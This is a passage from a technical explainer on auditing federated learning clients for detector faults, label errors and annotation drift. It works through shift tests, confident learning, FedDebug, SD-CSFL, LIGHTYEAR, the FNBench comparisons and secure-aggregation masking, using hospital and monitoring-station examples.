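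MMD becomes slow with many examples and loses power when each example consists of many numbers. So Rabanser and colleagues also reduced each image to a short list of numbers and ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each number in the list. Running more tests produces more false alarms, so they lowered the p-value threshold for each test. With 32 numbers and an overall significance level of 5%, at least one p-value must be below 0.05/32, or about 0.0016, to detect a shift.

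The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10 with several kinds of change, such as added noise or missing examples of one class. Using an existing classifier's output probabilities as the short list gave the best results overall. This suits federated learning because every client already has the shared model.

Rabanser and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it does better than guessing on examples it wasn't trained on, the inputs have changed. The examples it most confidently classifies as new are worth showing to a radiologist or technician, who may recognise the cause.

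None of these tests can detect annotation drift if the distribution of images stays the same. When a hospital adopts a new edition of the grading manual, P(Y|X) changes but P(X) does not, so the null hypothesis p(x) = q(x) is still true. A test at the 5% level will raise an alarm 5% of the time, the same rate as with no drift, no matter how many mammograms are tested.

The client has the labels, however, so it can run the test separately within each recorded category. If the new edition moves some breasts from (b) to (c), the images recorded as (c) will look different from last year's. A change in the hospital's patients or detector could have the same effect, so someone still has to look at the images.

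### Class proportions

Label shift and a change in recording practice can both alter the category counts. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) shows how to estimate the true class proportions of new data from a model's predictions alone. The client can compare this estimate with the proportions its staff recorded.

Let y be an example's true class and ŷ the class the model predicts. In the new data, the share of examples that the model assigns to class i is

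q(ŷ = i) = Σⱼ q(ŷ = i | y = j) · q(y = j)

The client can count the left-hand side. It doesn't know how often the model confuses one class with another in the new data. But under label shift each class looks the same as before, so a fixed model must confuse the classes at the same rates as before:

q(ŷ = i | y = j) = p(ŷ = i | y = j)

The terms on the right are the entries of the confusion matrix C, which the client can measure on earlier examples with trustworthy labels. The true proportions are then C⁻¹ multiplied by the predicted proportions. This works only if C is invertible and every class in the new data also occurred in the earlier data. The method is called black-box shift estimation because it uses only the model's outputs.

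For example, a model for breast masses calls 90% of malignant masses malignant, and also 20% of benign ones. This month it calls 41% of the new masses malignant. If the true malignant share is π, then

0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.41, so π = 0.21 / 0.7 = 0.30

With 400 masses, the 41% figure has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. Dividing by 0.7 raises this to 3.5 points for the estimate of π. If the model separated the classes less well, the divisor would be smaller and the estimate less certain.

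A miscalibrated detector breaks the assumption that each class still looks the same. Suppose the malignant share is 30%, as before, but the detector now makes every image brighter. The model classifies 95% of malignant masses and 35% of benign ones as malignant, so the predicted malignant share is 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.35 × 0.7 = 53%. Using the old confusion matrix, the client would calculate a malignant share of (0.53 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 47%.

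Lipton and colleagues also use the estimate to correct the model, by weighting each training example by q(y)/p(y). Here, malignant masses would count 1.57 times and benign ones 0.76 times, correcting for a change in patients that never happened. A different fault could go completely undetected. If the model began calling 76% of malignant masses and 26% of benign ones malignant, it would still call 41% of all masses malignant, and the estimate would stay at 30%.

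Lipton and colleagues propose a test of the assumption that only the proportions have changed. The client reweights its old images to match the estimated proportions, then measures how far their average features are from those of the new images, as in MMD. If the assumption holds, the difference should be no larger than sampling error. With the bright detector, the old images would still be darker than the new ones after reweighting. The client can also have experts check a sample of new masses and measure the confusion matrix again.

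This month's labels don't affect this month's estimate. If the model's predictions imply that 30% of masses are malignant and the staff recorded 20%, either the labels or the model's error rates have probably changed. But if the old labels contained the same mistake, the confusion matrix does too, and the two figures may agree. The comparison also misses errors that don't change the totals, as in the earlier example of the two mammogram readers.

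### Relabelling a sample

To find out whether the labels themselves are right, the client can ask a second expert to grade a random sample of cases without seeing the original labels or the model's predictions. If a fraction e of all labels is wrong, the chance that a sample of n cases contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If 5% of labels are wrong, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one error (1 − 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.951). For the same chance, you need a sample of 29 if the error rate is 10% and 299 if it is 1%.

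If the expert finds no errors among 59 cases, the client can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 5%, but it may still be 3%. Measuring the rate takes many more cases than detecting that it isn't zero. To estimate a rate of 5% to within 2 percentage points, the client needs about 456 cases.

These sample sizes are correct only if the expert recognises every error. An expert who recognises only 80% of them would find errors in 4% of cases instead of 5%, which raises the required sample from 59 to 74. The sizes also apply only to the group the client samples from. If 4% of a hospital's mammograms are in one category, a random sample of 59 will contain only two or three of them. To check a rare category or a new scanner, the hospital should draw 59 cases from that category or scanner.

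For annotation drift, the sample should include cases from before and after the suspected change, in random order and without dates. If the expert agrees with most of the old labels but moves many of the new ones from (c) to (b), the hospital's grading rule has probably changed, though this doesn't show which rule is better. An expert who has always followed the same mistaken rule as the original reader would miss the errors, so the client also needs a written standard and someone from outside the department.

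### Agreement between annotators

Routine double grading gives a similar check without a special audit. Raw agreement looks better than it is, because two people who grade at random will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The two mammogram readers described earlier agreed on whether density code 1 applied in about 87% of examinations. One gave the code to 34% of examinations and the other to 35%, so they would have agreed on 55% by chance (0.34 × 0.35 + 0.66 × 0.65). Kappa is therefore (0.87 − 0.55) / 0.45, or about 0.71.

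Low agreement between annotators shows that some labels are unreliable, but high agreement is weaker evidence that the labels are right. In a task with two classes, two annotators who each make independent errors in 5% of cases will disagree in 9.5% of them, but if both learned the same mistaken rule, they may never disagree. A fall in agreement after a staff change may show when one annotator started to use a different rule.

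### Searching all labels with a model

People can check only a small share of the labels, so a client might use a model to choose which ones to check. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a widely used method. The client first splits its data into parts (four in the paper's experiments). It trains a model on all but one part, records the predicted probabilities for the part it left out, and repeats this until every example has a prediction from a model that didn't train on it.

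Each class j then gets its own threshold:

tⱼ = average probability of class j among the examples labelled j

If an example's label isn't class j but its probability for class j is at least tⱼ, the method counts it as a probable member of class j. When several classes meet their thresholds, it picks the one with the highest probability. Suppose the thresholds are 0.7 for density category (b) and 0.6 for (c). A mammogram labelled (b) with probabilities of 0.25 for (b) and 0.65 for (c) has a suspected label error. One with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.5 reaches neither threshold, so the method leaves it out of the count.

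Separate thresholds help because models are often more confident about some classes than others. The counts also show which classes staff confuse. In ImageNet, the method estimated that 645 images of missiles were labeled "projectile", a broader class.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every error exactly under certain conditions. The chance of a wrong label must depend only on the true class, and each label must be more likely for examples of its own class than for examples of any other. The predicted probabilities may contain errors, as long as they don't push an example across a threshold.

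In practice, confident learning works well when label errors are scattered. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested it on 5,000 training examples with several kinds of human and artificial label errors. The method ranked wrong labels above right ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.967 to 0.998, where 1 is perfect. It was less reliable at counting errors. When 19.7% of labels were wrong at random, it estimated 22.9%, and about a quarter of the labels it flagged were actually right.

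The paper's own method, a label-swap audit, examines only the finished model. It took 14 to 27 seconds, while confident learning needed four more training runs on the whole dataset. The audit ranked labels slightly less well than confident learning on two of the human label sets, but estimated 19.2% in the random test. Its speed would suit a client with little computing power.

Confident learning can also agree poorly with human judgment. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports a mismatch on CIFAR-10 between the errors it flags and those that people recognise. The client should therefore have someone review the flagged cases, and keep the random sample for estimating the error rate, because a sample of flagged cases would contain far more errors than the data as a whole.

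### Errors the model has learned

This kind of search misses systematic errors because the model learns from the same labels it is used to check. Suppose a hospital always labels category (c) mammograms as (b) when the dense tissue is in a single region. A model trained on these labels might give such an image a 95% probability of being (b). That matches the recorded label, so the search wouldn't flag it. Leaving a quarter of the data out of training and checking it afterward doesn't help, because the other three quarters contain the same error.

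If staff record (b) instead of (c) 90% of the time, the search can flag the correct labels as errors. The model learns to give these images a 90% probability of (b). With a threshold of 0.85 for (b), the search flags the 10% that staff correctly recorded as (c). An automatic clean-up would then relabel or delete the only correctly labelled examples.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examined a dataset of scanned documents with 400,000 labels, in which nobody had specified the boundaries between some categories. Labeling errors were frequent and went in the same direction in the training, validation and test data. Confident learning gave high confidence scores to the wrong labels, and the researchers concluded that they needed human review to establish the error rate.

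Validation doesn't help detect errors in the training labels if the validation labels contain the same errors. *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) describes an experiment under these conditions in which models still appeared to perform well when up to 25% of the labels were wrong.

A hospital can check its labels by running a model trained only by other clients on its own images and sending an expert the cases where the model and the labels disagree. This can expose a labeling mistake if the other clients' labels follow the right rule. A shared model that the hospital has helped train for many rounds may have learned part of the mistake. If every hospital uses the same faulty labeling manual, only a person with a better standard can find the mistake.

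### What a client can report

A client can send the server a summary of its data without sending the records. *FIELDING* (Li, Avdiukhin and colleagues, 2024) compares three kinds of summary. The paper's system groups similar clients into clusters, trains a separate model for each, and moves clients between clusters when their data change.

| Summary | What the client sends | Changes it can reflect |
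|---|---|---|
| Label distribution | The share of its examples in each class | Label shift, and covariate shift that alters the class proportions |
| Input embedding | An average of the features a network computes from its inputs | Changes in P(X), even without labels |
| Gradient | The gradient of the loss on its data | Changes in P(X), P(Y) or P(Y\|X) |

Li and colleagues tested the three summaries on a form of annotation drift, using street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. At each drift event, a randomly chosen half of the clients each swapped the labels of two classes. Clustering by gradients kept accuracy up, while clustering by labels or embeddings did about as well as no clustering.

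Embeddings contain no labels, so they can't reflect the swap. The label distribution can change, but the change is misleading. If a hospital with 30% of its images in (b) and 40% in (c) swaps the two labels, it reports 40% and 30%, the same as a hospital with correct labels and that mix of patients. If the two categories were equally common, the distribution wouldn't change.

With 302 clients and a dataset of satellite images, clustering by label distributions took 0.05 seconds, while a gradient-based method took 37.92 seconds. The gradient-based method also required each client to spend an average of 116.7 seconds transferring the model and gradient, and 50.4 seconds computing. Gradients from a poorly trained model were of little use for clustering. After 100 or 200 rounds, clustering by gradients produced groups as varied as the full set of clients, though after 1,500 rounds its results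 came close to those of clustering by labels.

For Cityscapes, Li and colleagues avoided part of this problem by training a small model beforehand on 200 images per class and giving every client a copy. Because the model is fixed, an auditor can also conclude that if a client's gradient changes from one month to the next, its data must have changed. Checking gradients with a single fixed model can still miss a fault. In the monitoring example, the station with a gain of 1.2 has the same gradient as the honest stations at a weight of 0.91, so computing gradients with two different models would be safer.

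*FIELDING* is designed to improve model accuracy, and the published version (Li, Avdiukhin and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of 2.4 to 6.9% over earlier clustering methods. It doesn't determine whose labels are right, so a cluster of hospitals with swapped labels would get a model that has learned the swap. An auditor should treat a client's move to another cluster as a reason to inspect that client's labels.

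Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and López García propose a check that uses the trained models themselves. In Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and López García (2026), *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow*, each client trains the same starting model on its own data and sends the resulting weights. The server then computes a divergence for every pair of clients i and j:

dᵢⱼ = ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ / (½(‖wᵢ‖ + ‖wⱼ‖))

The check reports "client drift" when a client's divergence from the others exceeds a threshold. The server can then remove the client or put it in another cluster. The researchers name labelling errors and worn equipment as possible causes. They tested the check on 50,000 synthetic cancer records, divided by country among ten clients of similar size. It found no drift, but they hadn't added any faults, so the test doesn't show how many it would catch.

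Filtering the monitoring stations by divergence could remove the wrong ones. Each ordinary station reaches a weight of 2 when it trains alone, and the station with a gain of 1.2 reaches 1.667, so their divergence is 0.333/1.833, or 0.18. The station that overcounts asthma cases by 20% reaches 2.4, which also gives 0.18. The accurate station with an older population reaches 3, and its divergence from the ordinary stations is 0.4. A threshold of 0.3 would remove this accurate station and keep both faulty ones.

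These summaries aren't fully private either. Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and López García acknowledge that an attacker who intercepts a client's weights may reconstruct its data, and their method relies on a server the clients trust. Li and colleagues raise privacy concerns about all three of their summaries. Brunner and Montuoro describe competing manufacturers whose label distributions would reveal the share of their parts that are defective, which they want to hide.

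A client can reveal much less by reporting the results of its own checks. The report might give the date of the last calibration, the gain and offset before adjustment, the software version, and the number of labels an expert changed out of the number checked. This kind of outside evidence could distinguish the two hospitals that send identical updates, one with a rare tumour and one with a broken records system. The server has to trust the report, but an honest client with a faulty detector has little reason to falsify it.

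### Which check can find which fault

| Fault or change | Range check | Known standard | Two-sample test on inputs | Black-box shift estimation | Blind relabelling | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong gain from the start | Only if extreme | Yes | No, without a sound earlier sample | No, without a sound confusion matrix | Unlikely | No |
| Gain that changes later | Only if extreme | Yes, at the next calibration | Yes, with enough raw readings | May mistake it for label shift | Unlikely | Unlikely |
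| Real label shift | No | No | Usually | Yes, with the new proportions | No errors to find | No errors to find |
| Random label errors | No | No | No | Only if recorded proportions change | Yes | Yes, while most labels are right |
| Systematic label errors from the start | No | No | No | No, if the confusion matrix includes them | Yes, with a correct standard | No |
| Annotation drift | No | No | No, if P(X) is unchanged | Only if recorded proportions change | Yes, with older cases included | Partly, while most labels follow the old rule |

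## Checking individual updates against outside evidence

A server that receives each client's update separately can check it without trusting the client by using reference data, a small set of examples whose inputs and labels someone has verified independently of the clients. Outlier tests only compare updates with one another, but reference data lets the server check them against known answers.

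If the reference data include biopsy-confirmed images of the rare tumour and of cysts, the server could distinguish the hospital that treats the tumour from the one whose records system marks cysts as malignant. The first hospital's update should lower the loss on the tumour images, and the second's should raise it on the cyst images. Without images of the rare tumour, the first hospital's update might seem only harmful.

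### Scoring one update

The server can score an update in four steps:

1. Run the shared model w, from which the clients started the round, on the reference data. Record the average loss separately for each class c and each condition s, such as a make of detector.
2. Add one client's update u to the model, alone and at full strength, and run the result on the same examples.
3. Calculate the change in loss, Δ(c, s) = L(w + u; c, s) − L(w; c, s). A positive value means that the update makes the model worse on that class under that condition.
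4. Compare each Δ with the same client's values in earlier rounds and with the other clients' values in this round.

Applying the update alone avoids diluting it through averaging. If seven hospitals have equal weight, averaging shrinks each update to a seventh of its length.

The score does little to distinguish faulty updates from good ones at the start of training, when almost any update helps. Suppose each monitoring station trains to its own best weight before reporting, and the reference data are accurate readings with a true weight of 2. At w = 0 the loss is 2. A working station's update lowers it to 0, and the update from the faulty station, which has a gain of 1.2, lowers it to 0.056, so both score well. Near the end, with the shared weight at 1.967, the loss is only 0.0006. The working station's update still lowers it to 0, but the faulty station's update raises it to 0.056.

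### When the overall loss improves and one class gets worse

Suppose a hospital's export script starts recording extremely dense breasts, category (d), as category (c). The server scores the hospital's update on 1,000 reference mammograms and gets these losses, which are invented for this example but plausible.

| Category | Reference images | Loss before | Loss after | Change | Contribution to overall change |
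|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 100 | 0.50 | 0.46 | −0.04 | −0.004 |
| (b) | 400 | 0.60 | 0.54 | −0.06 | −0.024 |
| (c) | 400 | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.040 |
| (d) | 100 | 0.60 | 0.95 | +0.35 | +0.035 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.630 | 0.597 | −0.033 | −0.033 |

Overall the update looks useful, but the row for (d), and only that row, shows the fault. The loss on (c) falls the most, partly because the hospital now trains the model to answer (c) more often.

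An honest update can also raise the loss on (d). If a hospital has few such images, training on its own data makes the model slightly worse at recognising them. The hospital's earlier updates help separate the two cases. Suppose they raised the loss on (d) by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The new rise of 0.35 is then five standard deviations above that average.

The effects of updates shrink as training proceeds, so the server should first subtract the other clients' median change in the same round from the client's own change, then compare the remainder with the client's past. If the script was wrong from the first round, the hospital's history contains the same error, so the new value won't stand out.

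### Matching the reference data to the client

The unusual monitoring station, which serves an older population, shows why conditions matter. Its best weight is 3, while eight other stations have a best weight of 2 and one with inflated asthma counts has 2.4. The shared weight is 2.14. The server has reference data from an ordinary population and an older one.

| Station | Change in loss, ordinary population | Change in loss, older population |
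|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.010 | +0.130 |
| Inflated counts | +0.070 | −0.190 |
| Older population, correct counts | +0.490 | −0.370 |

When the only reference data comes from ordinary patients, the honest station with older patients looks seven times as harmful as the faulty one. But the honest station's update removes all the loss on data from older patients, while the faulty station's update raises the loss on data from ordinary patients, the population it serves.

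The server should therefore first check whether an update improves the model under the client's own conditions, which requires knowing those conditions. If the server didn't know which population each station served, it could mistake the faulty station for one whose patients are a little older than average.

### How much reference data the server needs

Both models see the same images, so the server can calculate the change in loss for each image and average the changes. If these changes have a standard deviation of s, the average over n images has a standard error of s/√n. To detect a true rise of δ with 90% probability, while allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm, the server needs about

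n = (2.93 · s / δ)²

With s = 0.8, detecting the rise of 0.35 takes 45 images of category (d). A rise of 0.1 would take about 550.

Repeated testing increases the number of images needed. Seven hospitals, four categories and 300 rounds make 8,400 comparisons, and at a 5% error rate about 420 would be false alarms even if no update had any real effect. Reducing the expected number of false alarms to one raises the requirement from 45 images per category to 128. Testing five makes of detector separately gives 20 combinations of category and make, which need 2,560 images in total. Reusing the same images in every round saves money, but averaging over rounds then can't correct for an unlucky choice of images.

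As with relabelling, a random sample would contain too few rare cases. It is better to collect similar numbers of examples for each combination of class and condition, and weight the results afterwards if an overall figure is needed.

A larger reference set can't make up for a missing condition or a different labelling standard. For example, a set graded under the 2003 edition of the density scale would make a hospital that had correctly adopted the 2013 edition look faulty. The server should also keep a separate set for the final test, because choosing updates by their reference scores gradually fits the model to the reference examples.

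Collecting such data may be the main obstacle. Jiang and colleagues call a perfectly labelled dataset on the server "a hard assumption", and their benchmark omits two methods that depend on one. They also suggest that the server's operator could pay for a small curated test set, which is less demanding.

Checking updates against reference data doesn't require most clients to be sound, but scoring them by the change in loss can still miss a fault that every client shares. If all ten stations have a gain of 1.2 from the start, the shared weight rises from 0 to 1.667 and the reference loss falls from 2 to 0.056, without any update raising it. Once training settles, every update is zero, and so is every change in loss. The server could find the fault only by knowing that a loss below 0.056 was possible, for example from a model trained on the reference data alone. If the fault began after the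 shared weight had reached 2, all ten updates would raise the loss in the same round.

### FedNS: the size of gradients on the client's own data

Several methods use other evidence instead of verified labels. One is FedNS, from the study in which Li and colleagues distorted the images at 15 of 20 clients. In the first round, each client measures the length of the loss gradient on successive small batches of its own images and reports the results to the server. The server divides the clients into two clusters by these measurements and classifies the cluster with the higher values as clean. From then on, it gives the clients in that cluster more weight in the average than the others.

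Li and colleagues report one detection test, in which they distorted every image at 15 of the 20 clients and divided the data randomly. With the best settings, FedNS classified all 20 clients correctly on both CIFAR-10 and PathMNIST. With a different measure of gradient length and single-image batches, it classified only 60% correctly on PathMNIST, below the 75% it would have scored by labeling every client noisy.

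The method assumes that faulty inputs produce smaller gradients. That is plausible for blur and low contrast, which remove detail, but a wrong gain can make them larger. In the first round at the monitoring stations, the honest gradients have a length of 2, and the station with a gain of 1.2 has a gradient of length 2.4. Clustering by length would classify the faulty station as clean and the nine honest ones as noisy. A gain of 0.8 gives a length of 1.6, which the server would classify correctly. An offset of 0.5 gives a length of exactly 2, so the server couldn't distinguish that station from the honest ones.

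Because the server always forms two clusters, it will classify some clients as noisy even when all are honest. It scores each client only once, so a detector that fails in round 50 keeps the weight it was given in round 1. Li and colleagues didn't test clients with fewer than half their images distorted, because they reasoned that such faults barely affect the shared model.

Their results also support keeping suspect clients in the average. With the clean clients' weight doubled, accuracy on randomly divided CIFAR-10 was 88.7% when the noisy clients' weight was multiplied by 0.3, and 82.8% when they were excluded. When the data were uneven, the figures were 88.3% and 75.3%. The model could still learn something from distorted images with correct labels.

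### FedDebug: activity inside the clients' models

Brunner and Montuoro found that a network's internal representations can change even when its validation loss doesn't. Gill, Anwar and Gulzar's *FedDebug* uses similar evidence to compare clients within one round, without needing real images or labels.

The server generates images of random noise and keeps up to ten on which at least five clients' models predict the same class, with a different group of clients agreeing each time. It runs every client's model on each image and records which neurons are active, meaning that their output exceeds 0.003. It then leaves out one client at a time and counts the neurons that are active in all the remaining models. If leaving out hospital 3 gives 70 shared neurons and leaving out any other hospital gives about 50, hospital 3 is the suspected faulty client. To find more faulty clients, the server removes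 hospital 3 and repeats the procedure.

When one client among 10, 30 or 50 had all of its labels wrong, FedDebug identified it on every test input. Gill and colleagues chose this severe fault because milder ones hardly affected the shared model. With 60% of one client's labels wrong, accuracy fell only from 73.8% to 71.1%. When 40% were wrong, FedDebug identified the client on about 87.5% of inputs with one type of network and 58% with another.

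With two to seven faulty clients, the method identified 90.3% of them on average, but only 50 to 80% when 50 clients trained ResNet-50. It was generally more accurate when each client had more data. Gill and colleagues also tested clients with unequal amounts of data, but assigned the classes at random. These tests did not include a client like the hospital that alone screens younger women, whose model might differ for good reasons.

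FedDebug assumes that most clients behave normally. If six of ten hospitals followed the same mistaken manual, the method would tend to flag one of the other four. It also assumes there is a fault to find, because it always flags the client whose removal leaves the most shared neurons, even when no client is faulty. It is therefore better suited to investigating a round that has clearly gone wrong than to routine monitoring.

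### SD-CSFL: confidence on synthetic images

Alharbi, Kerim and colleagues, in *SD-CSFL*, test each client's model on images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. They asked for artistic versions of each class, with exaggerated effects and bold brushstrokes. The server runs every model on a sample with similar numbers from each class and calculates the entropy of its answers:

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

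where pₖ is the probability that the model gives to class k. With ten classes, H is 0 for complete certainty and 2.30 when all classes seem equally likely. The server averages H over the images, ranks the clients, and keeps those between the 30th and 70th percentiles. It repeats this every round.

The researchers tested only deliberate attacks, some that alter updates directly and some that plant a hidden trigger in the model. When 40% of the 30 clients were compromised, SD-CSFL detected all the attackers. It also reportedly removed 17% of honest clients with moderately uneven data and 20% with more uneven data.

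The published rule should produce higher false alarm rates than these. Keeping the middle 40% of 30 clients means removing 18. If 12 of those are attackers, the other six are a third of the 18 honest clients. The rule removes 18 clients in every round even when none are faulty. A removed client doesn't receive the next shared model unless the server uses a variant that sends it a slightly altered copy, so an honest client may fall behind and its next update may look more unusual.

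Label faults pose a more basic problem, because the score doesn't depend on whether the answers are right. Suppose a hospital consistently swaps categories (b) and (c), and its model learns to do the same. Where an accurate model gives probabilities of 0.8 for (b) and 0.1 for (c), this one gives 0.1 and 0.8. The sum contains the same terms in a different order, so H is identical.

Each image already has a class label from its prompt, which the server uses only to balance the sample. If people checked those labels, the server could measure loss by class on the same images. Alharbi and colleagues used about 1,450 synthetic images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes (14,523 in total), but only 39 for each of 525 bird species. Having 39 images per species may be enough for an average over all species, but it is too few to find a moderate fault in one.

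The comparisons of test images are useful whatever the score. A balanced sample gave higher accuracy and let fewer hidden triggers through than an unbalanced one. Real CIFAR-10 images also worked slightly better than synthetic ones. A generator may be even less suitable for medical images, where a plausible picture could lack the detail that determines the grade.

### Kernel agreement on another client's data

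Two networks can have very different weights and give identical answers. For example, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, reorders the weights without changing the output. But a small change to an important weight can alter many predictions. *Beyond Parameter Space* (Konstantin, Zachow and Mukhopadhyay, 2026) therefore compares how models respond to data instead of measuring distances between their weights.

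Their method, LIGHTYEAR, has no server. Clients send their models to one another, and each client tests the models it receives on its own validation data. For each validation example x, the client calculates J(x), which lists how much each of the model's C outputs would change if each weight in the final layer changed slightly. For every pair of examples a and b it then calculates

K(a, b) = J(a) · J(b) / C

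A large value for a pair of examples means that adjusting the final layer to change the answer for one would also change the answer for the other. The table of these values is a neural tangent kernel (NTK) restricted to the final layer. The client centres its own table and the other model's, scales both to length 1, multiplies matching entries and adds up the products to get a score. The score is 1 when the two tables have the same pattern. The client averages only the models that score at least 0.6, and makes smaller changes to its own model as training goes on.

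Konstantin and colleagues tested LIGHTYEAR with clients that added noise to their weights, reversed their sign, or sent random weights. With one noisy client among the five hospitals supplying tissue images, LIGHTYEAR reached 89.5% accuracy, compared with 58.8% for the plain mean. With four of the five hospitals faulty, it reached 77.7%. On the handwriting task with eight clients, LIGHTYEAR's accuracy fell from 90.7% with one noisy client to 81.4% with seven, while the plain mean's fell from 86.0% to 31.2%. A client can reject a faulty majority because it judges every model against its own.

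These were corrupted weights, however, and the method may not detect wrong labels. A network's final layer usually multiplies a list of features φ(x) by one set of weights per class. The slope of each class score with respect to its own weights is then φ(x), so K(a, b) equals φ(a) · φ(b), plus a constant that centring removes, and does not depend on the final-layer weights. If two hospitals' networks extract the same features and one swaps (b) and (c) in its final layer, their agreement is exactly 1. Using probabilities instead of class scores doesn't help, because the swap again only reorders the terms of a sum. In practice wrong labels would also change the features somewhat, but possibly not enough to bring the score below 0.6.

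The method also depends on the judging client being sound. A hospital with a faulty detector judges other models against its own images and model, so it may reject good ones. Communication also grows quickly with the number of clients. Seven hospitals exchange 14 models per round through a server, but 42 if each sends its model to every other hospital. For 100 clients, the figures are 200 and 9,900.

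### Detecting a fault or training well despite it

Most of the LIGHTYEAR results are accuracies of the trained models. They show that the models did well despite the faulty clients, but not that each client identified the faulty ones correctly. Some of the advantage may also come from giving every hospital its own model, which could help hospitals with different scanners even if all of them were honest.

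FedNS raised accuracy from the plain mean's 76.1% to 78.9% on CIFAR-10-N, which contains real human labelling errors. Those errors were probably spread over all the clients, so there may have been no clean group to find. The better result shows that changing the weights helped, but it does not show whether "clean" and "noisy" were the right descriptions.

Someone who only wants a better shared model might not mind this, but an auditor would, because the hospital's labels remain wrong until someone tells the hospital. To judge a detector, the auditor needs to know how many faulty clients it finds, how many honest ones it flags, and what it does when there is no fault. FedDebug's tests measure only the first, and SD-CSFL's tests measure the first two for attacks.

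### Comparing methods for noisy labels

Jiang and colleagues, in the FNBench benchmark, measured tolerance for label errors and did not score detection. They compared 18 methods under the same conditions, mostly with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The table shows the plain mean, the median, Krum and four methods designed for noisy labels:

- Co-teaching trains two networks at each client, and each network selects examples that probably have correct labels for the other.
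- Symmetric CE changes the loss so that the model's own predictions also count as evidence about the label.
- RFL shares the average features of each class among the clients.
- FedELC separates clients into clean and noisy groups by their loss on each class, trains the two groups differently, and corrects labels.

The figures are F1 scores in per cent, except those for the shop images, which are the best test accuracy. The CIFAR-10 columns use the same uneven data split.

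| Method | CIFAR-10, random flips, 0–40% | CIFAR-10, random flips, 0–80% | CIFAR-10, one class confused with another, 0–40% | CIFAR-10-N, human errors | News articles, random flips, 0–40% | Shop images, labels from web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 62.7 | 44.5 | 63.8 | 73.0 | 63.1 | 69.3 |
| Median | 63.4 | 47.5 | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.0 | 69.0 |
| Krum | 27.6 | 19.6 | 15.3 | 29.9 | 45.7 | 67.3 |
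| Co-teaching | 63.5 | 43.6 | 62.6 | 59.7 | 63.4 | 69.8 |
| Symmetric CE | 60.3 | 53.2 | 56.9 | 60.4 | 65.4 | 69.6 |
| RFL | 46.6 | 19.3 | 43.8 | 52.3 | 30.7 | 71.8 |
| FedELC | 71.6 | 57.7 | 72.8 | 82.3 | 61.1 | 71.6 |

FedELC is the best of these methods in all four CIFAR-10 columns, but the plain mean beats it on the news articles. RFL has the highest accuracy of any method on the shop images, but the lowest score of the 15 methods tested on news articles with 0–40% random flips. A good result on one kind of label error is therefore weak evidence that a method will do well on another.

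The number of classes also matters. On CIFAR-100-N, which has human errors in 100 classes, the plain mean scored 55.6 and FedELC 53.0 with the same kind of uneven division. When each client held only a few classes, FedELC scored 53.1 and the plain mean 44.2. Jiang and colleagues conclude that simple methods are surprisingly good at handling human errors. They mostly used the settings each method's authors recommended, so some methods might do better after tuning.

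FedELC's grouping of clients could in principle be used to detect noisy clients, but an F1 score for the shared model doesn't measure whether the grouping was correct. In the tests with random flips, error rates rose steadily from client to client, so there was no natural boundary between clean and noisy clients.

### Accidental errors and deliberate flipping together

Label errors are hardest to handle when some clients are careless and another flips labels on purpose. Suppose staff at hospital A get 12% of labels wrong at random, while someone at hospital B deliberately changes 40% of the (d) labels to (c). Because (d) makes up 10% of B's images, only 4% of B's labels are wrong. A rule that ranks hospitals by overall error rate would flag A and pass B, although B's update does more harm to patients with extremely dense breasts.

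Scoring each update by class on reference data distinguishes Hospital A from Hospital B. A's random errors make the model less confident in every category, while B's update raises the loss mainly on (d). Jiang and colleagues found that separating clients by their loss on each class worked better than selecting examples without regard to class.

Their closest test to an accident combined with an attack gave half the clients random label flips and the other half labels systematically confused between classes. With error rates of 0 to 40% on CIFAR-10 data divided unevenly among clients, FedELC scored 73.0, the plain mean 66.9 and Krum 19.8. Neither kind of error adapts to the defence, so the test covers two kinds of accident better than an accident combined with an attack.

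Automatic label correction is riskier when some of the errors are deliberate. It relies on the shared model's predictions, so if B has already taught the model to call some (d) images (c), the correction could change correct (d) labels at other hospitals to (c). Checking a sample of the proposed corrections by hand, especially when many of them change one particular label to another, would limit this risk.

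A high loss on (d) doesn't reveal intent, since a broken export script at hospital B would produce the same labels and the same update. The difference may appear only in how the hospital's staff or an attacker responds. Staff can repair a broken script, and the next update should improve. An attacker who learns which images the server uses can instead avoid changing the model's answers on them and flip labels for cases those images don't cover. The server should therefore keep the reference images private and replace some of them from time to time.

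## Checking when the server sees only sums

The server has to see an individual update to score it against reference data. Many systems hide individual updates from the server because an update can reveal the data it was computed from. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) note in *RoFL* that attackers have reconstructed clients' data from their gradients. Secure aggregation protects against this by showing the server only the sum of the updates.

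### How the masks cancel

The usual method hides each update with random numbers, called masks, that cancel in the sum. *LightSecAgg* (2021) explains it with three users. Suppose the users are hospitals and each update is a single number, 12 at hospital A, 15 at B and 40 at C. All sums wrap around at 1,000, so 1,315 becomes 315.

Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number from 0 to 999. A and B pick 431, A and C pick 872, and B and C pick 259. One hospital in each pair adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it.

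| Hospital | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | +431 + 872 | 315 |
| B | 15 | −431 + 259 | 843 |
| C | 40 | −872 − 259 | 909 |
| Sum | 67 | 0 | 2,067, which wraps to 67 |

The server gets the correct total, but the 315 from hospital A could hide any update, because every mask was equally likely.

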